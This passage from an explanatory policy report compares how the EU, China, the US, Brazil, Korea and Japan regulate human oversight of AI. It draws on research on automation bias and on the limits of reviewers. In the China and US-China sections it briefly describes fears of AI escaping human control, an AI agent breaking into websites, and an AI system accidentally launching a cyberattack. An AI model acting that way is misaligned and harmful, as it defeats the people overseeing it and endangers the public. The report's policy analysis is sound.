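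The main official reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows the EU's official ("harmonised") standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards in 2023, with an initial deadline of April 2025. In July 2026 the European Union was still citing the standards' "delayed availability", along with the late establishment of national authorities.

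Without the standards, each company has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means. But Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to include the deployer's duties in its own guidelines.

The case for waiting is reasonable. Before proposing the delay in November 2025, the European Commission consulted businesses and others and concluded that the problems could jeopardise the Act's application. A company that redesigns its software before the standards exist may have to redesign it again, which is particularly expensive for a small firm. And if a country has no functioning authority, careless companies can avoid the compliance costs that careful ones pay, with little risk.

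Parliament adopted its position on the proposal by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, MEPs wanted fixed dates for predictability. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Under the final law, the duties will start on those dates even if the standards are late again.

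The main argument against the delay is that applicants for loans and jobs must wait another 16 months for these protections. More than 100 civil society organisations objected to the wider package of digital reforms, and the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing core duties for high-risk systems. Much of Article 26 hardly depends on a technical standard. A bank can train a clerk, reduce her caseload and tell applicants about the model without waiting for CEN's standards. Lawmakers could have delayed only the design requirements and kept these simpler duties on schedule. The exemption for existing systems is harder to defend than the delay, because it rewards companies for launching before the rules apply.

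### What sandboxes allow

The Act also lets companies try out systems under official supervision in a regulatory sandbox. The company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The authority gives guidance and may not fine the company under the Act as long as the company follows the plan and guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage to others.

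Every member state must have at least one sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states, by August 2027. The AI Office may run another for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They generally need the informed consent of the people involved, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Omnibus extended this option to AI in products such as medical devices and lets member states create similar schemes for cars and machinery. The first bank could use such a test to find out what the clerk notices before real applicants depend on her, though the Act does not require this.

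### Do overseers catch errors?

Both laws assume that a capable person will notice when a system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined that assumption by comparing the requirements of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight with the research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people cannot do what the policies require. The policies may even cause harm, because a promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system.

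The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has since run an experiment on almost exactly the situation at the first bank. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending and hiring decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had some effect. Interviews with participants showed that they put their company's interests before fairness and needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

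*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect for race in an American experiment. In it, 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI. Without AI, or with a neutral system, they selected white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they followed its bias instead of correcting it, favouring the same group in up to 90 per cent of cases.

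Expertise and training only partly protect people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

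Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI critically. Half of them received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received unaltered advice. The sample is small, and the study had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped. But the results show that trained people can still follow bad advice, which makes a duty of mere awareness look inadequate.

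The design of the task also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, found that people who were sceptical of AI detected its errors more reliably. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they became more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting took less work. A bank that makes its clerk justify each veto in writing, but not each approval, gives her a similar reason to agree with the system.

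Evidence from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and for a time a technical fault caused their software to show some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff could also see other information about the family and check the score against it. This evidence is valuable because the staff were making real decisions with serious consequences, but it comes from a single office.

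*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, helps to reconcile these results. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone where people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

Most of these experiments include far more errors than a working system would produce, and the participants risk little by being wrong. Rarer errors are easier to miss, but an experienced employee may know things about a case that no experiment provides. The size of the effect at a real bank is therefore uncertain, but the evidence is strong enough that a bank should have to show that its oversight works rather than assume it.

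### When review adds errors

Even a reviewer who catches many mistakes can make the overall result worse. Suppose a loan model decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every case and corrects 40 per cent of the errors, leaving 30. But she also wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which creates about 28 new errors. The bank ends up with about 58 errors instead of 50.

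Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. After the review, the error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*). This is lower than *e* only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

The catch rate times the error rate must exceed the wrong-override rate times the share of correct decisions. In the example, the first product is 2 per cent and the second is 2.85 per cent. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 57 per cent of the errors, or wrongly overturn only about 2.1 per cent of the correct decisions.

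The same reviewer would be useful with a worse system. If the model got 100 cases wrong, she would reduce the errors to about 87, but if it got only 10 wrong, she would raise them to about 36. With her abilities, review reduces errors only when the system is wrong in more than about 7 per cent of cases. A bank that improves its model and leaves the review unchanged may therefore end up with a review that adds more errors than it removes.

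The formula weights all errors equally, but a wrong arrest is worse than a wrong release in many cases, and preventing a few disasters may justify a reviewer who adds many small mistakes. The formula also assumes that she reviews every case. If the model can identify 200 borderline cases that contain 40 of its 50 errors, and she reviews only those with the same abilities, she corrects 16 errors and adds about 5, which leaves roughly 39 errors in total. Complaints under Article 22 may also direct review toward likely errors, because people complain when they believe a decision was wrong, but they miss applicants who do not know that they can complain.

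### Blame without power

Critics also object that oversight can protect the organisation at the overseer's expense. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. The clerk at the first bank is in that position. Liu and Xu expect responsibility to become clearer if people can prove that they fulfilled their reasonable duties of control. The clerk could prove that she opened every file, but not that she had a real chance to find the fault.

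EU law partly avoids this. The AI Act puts its duties on the provider and the deployer, so the bank, not the clerk, pays the fine. But the bank could still discipline her, and it could cite her training certificate and her approval of each file as evidence that its oversight was in order. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

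One remedy is to test the oversight before anyone relies on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a bank has a veto button, a manual and a training course, and the first bank could easily pass. An experiment would measure how many errors the clerk catches and how many correct decisions she overturns.

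The bank could mix files with known errors into her normal work, much as airports show security staff fictional weapons on their X-ray screens. If she catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 26 and 54 per cent. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either way would take roughly 370 planted errors, and the result would apply only to that model, workload and type of error. But even a test with 50 planted errors would show whether she comes anywhere near the 57 per cent she needs.

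Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test, but it does require that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and an authority could reasonably ask for evidence that they can. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the harmonised standards should refer to current research on automation bias, which would make it harder for a company to rely on a warning label.

Green proposes a bigger change, shifting the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could adopt the system only after public review and democratic approval. For private banks, the closest equivalent in EU law is the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but the bank writes its own assessment and doesn't need the regulator's approval before using the system.

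The clerk cannot detect the neighbourhood effect, but a regulator with the records of 10,000 loans could do so in an afternoon. Regulators are short of staff, though, and several countries were late even in appointing theirs, so official approval could become as much of a formality as the clerk's. A regulator studying thousands of files will also not notice that one applicant's debt belongs to someone else with the same name. That applicant still needs a person who will read her file and can change the decision.

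## China: controllable AI as a state requirement

EU law assigns human oversight to particular people and organisations, while Chinese policy requires AI itself to be controllable. The Chinese word, *kekong*, means only that something can be controlled. Depending on the rule, the controller could be a user, a company or the state. In its 2017 AI development plan, the government promised "safe, reliable and controllable" progress. A Foreign Ministry spokesman used the same three adjectives in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

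### An older test for foreign technology

Chinese officials made "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) a requirement for buying technology before they applied it to AI. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so English translations vary. After Edward Snowden exposed American electronic surveillance in 2013, officials worried more that foreign suppliers could spy through their products or withdraw them. In 2014 the banking regulator told banks that about 75 per cent of their information technology should be secure and controllable by 2019. Later guidelines required suppliers to file source code with the regulator, which suspended the rules in 2015 after American and European objections.

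The idea outlasted those rules. The National Security Law of 2015 made secure and controllable core technology a national goal. Trial rules from 2017 required officials reviewing network products to consider whether an outsider could illegally control or interrupt a product, and whether the supplier could exploit customers' dependence.

Control in this sense mostly means independence from foreign suppliers. A bank that bought its loan model from a Chinese vendor and ran it on Chinese servers could probably meet this standard even if its clerks did not understand how the model worked.

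### What the AI principles ask for

In 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight principles for AI, including one headed "secure and controllable". Under this principle, developers should make their systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually make them auditable and traceable. These are qualities of a system, and the principle does not give any particular person the power to intervene.

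Under the committee's 2021 ethical norms, people may choose whether to accept an AI service, leave it whenever they like and halt an AI system at any time, and humans bear the final responsibility. Read literally, the norms go further than the EU's AI Act, which gives only a system's overseers the power to halt it. But a rejected loan applicant can't switch off her bank's model, and the norms are not binding.

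Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It asks developers to always keep AI under human control and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also asks companies that supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and laws, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system. A government that blocks a foreign chatbot for criticising its leaders could cite these provisions in its defence.

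TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, later began to provide the technical detail in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), written to implement the initiative. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet regulator. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and graded risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025).

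An appendix to version 2.0 of the framework calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), who quote both passages in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the framework is not binding. But they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Some standards on labelling AI-generated content followed the first version within about a year.

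"Humans" could mean an operator, a company's managers or a regulator. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe the fear behind the framework as AI escaping human control and therefore the Communist Party's control. China Daily (2025) reported a broader account of the aims from Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

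TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement and that people may lose the ability to predict or control the speed and direction of its development. An appendix covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary published by the Korean news site OhmyNews, the framework says that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person should approve high-risk operations, and that an agent should lose its credentials when it is retired. An inspector could check each of these measures, unlike the principles of 2019.

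The older meaning of "controllable" also survives. According to the same commentary, version 3.0 counts supply cuts caused by some countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, and its criteria for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty. A model that follows every instruction may therefore still be a safety problem because it runs on chips that the United States can withhold.

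A May 2026 Chinese policy on AI agents gives users a clearer role. Users should know which decisions an agent makes autonomously and should keep the final say, though a user who approves hundreds of steps an hour has the final say only formally. Developers must become better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

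### User, company or state

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They require companies to operate controls whose purpose the state decides. A provider is responsible for generated content as if it had produced it itself. It must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, among other things. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

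In 2024, TC260 set numerical thresholds for part of this. In tests, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and at most 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. The second limit stops companies from avoiding risk by refusing everything that sounds political. Few countries have defined control over a language model so precisely, but the test checks obedience to a list of forbidden subjects. The measures also protect individuals, for example against discrimination and breaches of privacy, and require providers to handle complaints. A provider that persistently breaks the rules may have to suspend its service.

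The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 comes much closer to European law and gives individuals control that they can use against companies. Under Article 24, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. For personalised marketing, companies must offer either an option that does not rely on the person's characteristics or an easy way to decline.

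Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 24 contains no exceptions for contracts or consent. On the other hand, it does not specify what a bank must do after an applicant refuses its automated decision, while the GDPR lets her demand a human reviewer. It also shares the weakness of the word "solely". Companies risk fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. When a government body breaks the law, its superiors or the data protection authorities can order it to improve and the responsible officials may face discipline, but these fines do not apply. (The GDPR also lets member states exempt public bodies from fines.)

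The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms give control to both users and the state. According to a guide by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) for the law firm Han Kun, platforms must let users turn off personalised recommendations and must explain the basic logic behind them. Platforms that could influence opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms and assess their security. The state's content requirements still apply when a user turns personalisation off.

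In July 2026 China began to regulate AI companions and similar services. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the rules cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to maintain an emotional relationship. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the first Chinese rules to treat manipulation through human-like behaviour as the main risk.

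Users, companies and the state all have some control here. Providers must give users a convenient way to leave and must promptly identify and respond to risks to users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 required a member of staff to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide. The state bans certain content and supervises the companies, chiefly through the CAC. The opening article lists national security and the public interest before the rights of citizens and organisations.

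These forms of control can conflict. The company can notice that a lonely teenager is in danger only by monitoring what he tells his AI companion, so protecting him also exposes his private life to the company. The exit button doesn't solve this, because the users most at risk are the least likely to press it.

### Shared principle or shared word?

There is a good case that China and Western states already share the principle. The 2021 norms and the May 2026 policy on agents both leave final decisions to people, and Article 24 gives individuals a remedy similar to one in European law. An expert quoted by China Daily said Framework 2.0 brings China closer to international norms such as trustworthy AI. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame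 and rank them.

In a 2026 article on AI's risks, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put political security first. He warned that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and generated text to threaten China's political system and ideology, and he called for the party's overall leadership in response, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and jobs have been secondary. The OhmyNews commentary contrasts China's concern about technology escaping the order of state and society with the United States' concern about it escaping humans.

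Chinese officials and researchers worry about both, so that contrast is too simple. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025) uses the Chernobyl disaster as a metaphor for what AI could do. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains the party's officials, wants safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. He also wants transparency about algorithms, data and human-machine interaction, partly so that investigators can establish responsibility after an accident. An engineer in Delft could agree with most of these proposals. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba write in a joint paper that AI poses challenges of ethics, order and security for all of humanity. Western authors would be less likely to list order between ethics and security, but Tsinghua and Alibaba do not treat it as a threat to either.

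Chinese lawyers also criticise their government's rules, at least on technical points. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue that the rules on human-like AI define key terms poorly, leave it unclear which companies they cover and use too simple a standard to identify vulnerable users. They propose setting separate duties for direct and indirect providers, considering users' mental condition and assessing risks before launch. Separate duties would help with the problem of the bank and its vendor.

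Western governments also use control over AI for their own purposes. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and lets national law exempt the police from the double check on facial recognition. A 2024 American law ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, partly out of concern that Beijing might influence the recommendation algorithm. The law was in effect a "secure and controllable" requirement. The American government has also tried to shape what a model may write. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality".

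These examples weaken the claim that only China links control of AI to state power, but they are narrower than China's content rules. Trump's order applies only to what the government buys, so everyone else may use models that don't meet its terms. TikTok could challenge the law against it up to the Supreme Court, although it lost. In China, the content duties apply to every generative service for the public, and courts work under the leadership of the party whose authority those duties protect. A Chinese citizen can invoke Article 24 against a bank but has no comparable right to a chatbot's answer about a forbidden subject.

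How much the two sides agree therefore depends on what they want to control. They agree most about systems that might escape all human control, because no government wants an agent that ignores its operators. They also overlap on automated decisions by companies, where Chinese and European law protect the individual in similar ways. They mostly share only the word "control" when it comes to information. A global text that called for "controllable AI" without saying who should control it would hide their disagreement about information, and China could sign it without changing any of its content rules.

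### The talks with the United States in 2026

The two governments described their own agreements differently. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American side called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's Foreign Ministry kept the term "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his new name for the technology. The ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

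The September agreement covered communication, not a standard of human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said later talks could address uncontrollable AI agents, as well as cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an important route to AI "for good and for all" and wanted the United Nations to play the central role in global governance.

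Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced on television that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). Xinhua, the official Chinese news agency, gave a different account, reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

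Bessent described an agreement limited to military uses, while Xinhua reported a proposal by Xi that covered all AI and did not mention the armed forces. The two accounts are compatible, but neither confirms the other. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments approved it after more than a year of negotiation, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*.

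Bessent's wording also contains two standards. If people must take part in any military decision, someone has to decide on targets for the drone that searches a valley for artillery. If the rule covers only "major military actions", the drone could probably choose them itself. In the same interview Bessent repeated the weaker version, that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. Seven weeks earlier the Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. China also has its own reasons to keep the limits loose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

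Trump's account was broader and vaguer. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, he rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI in his speech at the Shenzhen summit. Xi, by contrast, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 that could set rules for governing AI.

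The incident channel is the easiest part to test, because it either carries warnings or does not. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

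## Objections from other legal systems and cultures

China's government accepts the language of human control but keeps much of that control for itself. Brazil is a harder case for supporters of a shared principle because it is a democracy whose data protection law resembles the EU's, yet its government rejected a human reviewer as too expensive. Other objections come from governments that prefer giving advice to imposing duties, from philosophers who doubt that control should start with an individual, and from countries that could pass an oversight law but not enforce it.

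### Brazil's vetoed reviewer

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 let people ask a "natural person" (a human being) to review decisions that were made solely by computer and affected their interests. That December, President Michel Temer removed the words "natural person" by provisional measure, a decree that lapses unless Congress turns it into law. Congress turned the measure into law in 2019 but restored the human reviewer. It also told the data protection authority to consider an organisation's nature and size, or the volume of data it processes, when regulating the reviews.

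President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph on 8 July 2019, after the central bank and several ministries recommended it. Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) argued that requiring human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It also argued that the requirement would interfere with how banks assess credit risk, which would make credit scarcer and more expensive for consumers and affect even inflation and monetary policy.

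Congress could have overridden the veto by an absolute majority in both houses, but on 2 October 2019 it let the veto stand. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* (2019), a notice from the state-owned data processing company, points out that another machine may therefore do the review. Bolsonaro had also vetoed penalties that allow the authority to suspend a company's data processing, citing the stability of the financial system. Congress restored them, so it did not accept every warning about financial stability.

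The government exaggerated the cost, because companies only have to review decisions when someone asks. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a month, 2 per cent of the applicants request a review, and each review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 500 hours a month, enough work for three or four employees. The government's argument is stronger for very small loans, where 15 minutes of an employee's time may cost more than the lender would earn. But a government can exempt small loans without abolishing human review for mortgages.

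A machine reviewer is also a poor substitute for a human one in the cases that matter most. A program that rechecks the records may well discover that a lender has confused two people with the same name, but if the lender's model penalises applicants for their neighbourhood, running it again will produce the same refusal.

Brazil may yet restore human review through its general AI bill, number 2338/2023. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the version first introduced in the Senate, included a right to "human determination and participation" in AI decisions, subject to the context and the state of the technology. On 10 December 2024, the Senate approved a replacement text that would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, again with allowance for context, risk and technology. According to Vilela, a columnist for the newspaper BSB Capital, the text also requires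 human supervision of high-risk systems and bans systems that select and attack targets without human intervention.

The Senate's negotiators made concessions. Two researchers writing in Brasil de Fato found that the negotiators had removed most of the article protecting workers, including its guarantee of human review. One senator, Mecias de Jesus, proposed taking AI systems used by courts off the high-risk list if they had human supervision, according to the rapporteur's opinion published by the Senado Federal. Courts with a human supervisor could then have avoided the duties that make supervision effective.

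The bill has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since March 2025. A committee held 12 public hearings on it that year, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation. In June 2026 the Chamber's president put off the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). In July Congress postponed it again, until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal*, 2026).

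On 5 November the committee was still waiting for its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to give his opinion, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Any change by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate, and most of the law would apply only 730 days after publication. Even if the Chamber had passed the bill unchanged in December 2026, most of its duties would not have started before December 2028.

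Brazilian politicians have not rejected human control in principle. Six days later, Ribeiro said that people cannot delegate their own responsibilities to machines (Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026)). In June a Chamber committee had approved a separate consumer bill with a right to human review, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The remaining Brazilian objection is narrower and concerns low-stakes decisions that a company can easily reverse, for which a shared rule would need an exception.

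### South Korea's duties and Japan's advice

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, nuclear power, hiring and loan screening. Companies that provide such systems must arrange for people to manage and supervise them. They must also plan for risks, keep records and explain the results as far as technology allows. The science ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far less than the maximum under the EU's AI Act. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

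According to press reports when the law took effect, Korean officials indicated that a system may fall outside the high-impact category if a person makes the final decision. If regulators apply the law that way, it could cover the second of the two imaginary banks described earlier, which automates its loans and tests them carefully, but not the first, whose clerk approves scores she doesn't understand.

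Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, contains no duty of human oversight and no penalties. It set up a policy headquarters under the prime minister. Under the law, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. In voluntary guidelines for business, the government asks companies to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Other Japanese rules can still require human involvement. The health ministry, for instance, has said since 2018 that a doctor who uses AI bears final responsibility for the diagnosis.

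Under Japan's approach, officials can revise guidance in months and learn how companies use a new technology before deciding what to prohibit. The approach works less well for a rejected borrower whose lender ignores the guidance, because the AI law gives her nothing to enforce.

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against the member states of the Council of Europe, has long had to apply common rights to countries with different laws. It leaves governments some discretion, which it calls a *margin of appreciation*. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), a publisher challenged his conviction over a schoolbook with a frank section on sex. The court found no uniform European conception of morals and held that national authorities were in principle better placed to decide what protecting morals required, but it kept the power to make the final decision.

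The margin is usually wide where national practice varies, and narrower where most countries agree or an especially important right is at stake. In 2008 the Court ruled that Britain had exceeded this margin by keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. The Court added that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance.

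A principle of human control could work in a similar way. Every country would guarantee that a person with the power to change a serious automated decision will review it if someone objects. Each country would choose the reviewer, set the deadlines and decide which minor decisions to exempt. Review by a machine, which Brazil allows, would not meet this minimum. Japan could meet it through sectoral law or even guidance, provided that borrowers got their reviews in practice.

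National discretion needs outside supervision. The European Court of Human Rights enforces limits on the margin of appreciation, but no court could do so worldwide. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Brazil, has made little use of the doctrine. Without outside supervision, each government would judge how much discretion it had, as armies would under the "context-appropriate" control discussed in the weapons talks. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti objected in 1999 that a wide margin can also leave minorities unprotected from a majority that mistreats them.

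These legal differences are therefore a good reason to doubt that countries will soon accept a binding rule with one procedure and one set of fines, but not a reason to reject a general principle.

### Do cultures value control differently?

Some researchers suspect that the wish to control AI is culturally specific. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu et al., 2024) starts from a distinction in cultural psychology between two models of the self. People with an *independent* model see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while people with an *interdependent* model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and influenced by them. The researchers expected the independent model to be more common among European Americans and the interdependent model among Chinese people, with African Americans familiar with both.

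A pilot survey of 373 people first tested this assumption. Participants saw seven pictures with arrows between a person and the environment, and chose the one that showed their ideal balance of influence. On a scale where 7 meant the person strongly influences the environment, European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

The main survey covered 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one of six imagined uses of AI, such as managing a home, helping students or protecting wildlife. They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does, and how important it was to feel a connection with it. They also chose one description from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with little autonomy or one with autonomy. The researchers averaged these choices into a score for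 the AI's "capacities to influence", from 1 (lowest) to 2 (highest).

| Average answer | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese participants | Variation linked to group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Capacities to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The last column gives the effect size, which is the share of variation in the answers associated with group membership. For control it is only 5 per cent. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen European American would value control more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 65 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The Chinese average is also well above the midpoint of the scale, and Ge and colleagues note that it still reflects a desire for control.

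The groups differed far more on autonomy. About 76 per cent of the Chinese participants preferred an AI with autonomy, compared with 28 per cent of the European Americans. About half of the Chinese participants wanted AI to set the terms on which it interacts with people, compared with only a fifth of the other two groups. This is the study's best evidence for a cultural objection, because people who let a machine set the terms give up some control.

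But the survey asked about ideal helpers, and none of its six scenarios involved a weapon, a refused loan or an arrest. A person may want a spontaneous teaching assistant and still expect a human to decide on their mortgage. The Chinese sample, recruited in Beijing, was also younger, richer and 70 per cent male. The researchers excluded a third of the Chinese respondents for failing attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. The differences persisted when they included everyone, and when they controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. They call their findings preliminary, partly because they measured control with a single new question.

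Later research supports the claim about connection better than the claim about control. In two studies with more than 1,600 people, Dunigan Folk and colleagues reported in 2025 that East Asian participants felt more positive about social bonds with chatbots than participants of European descent or Americans did. Large international surveys mostly cover trust and regulation. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. They found that 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, but people can want regulation without wanting a human in charge of each system. Researchers still need to replicate Ge and colleagues' work on control directly, with representative samples and higher stakes.

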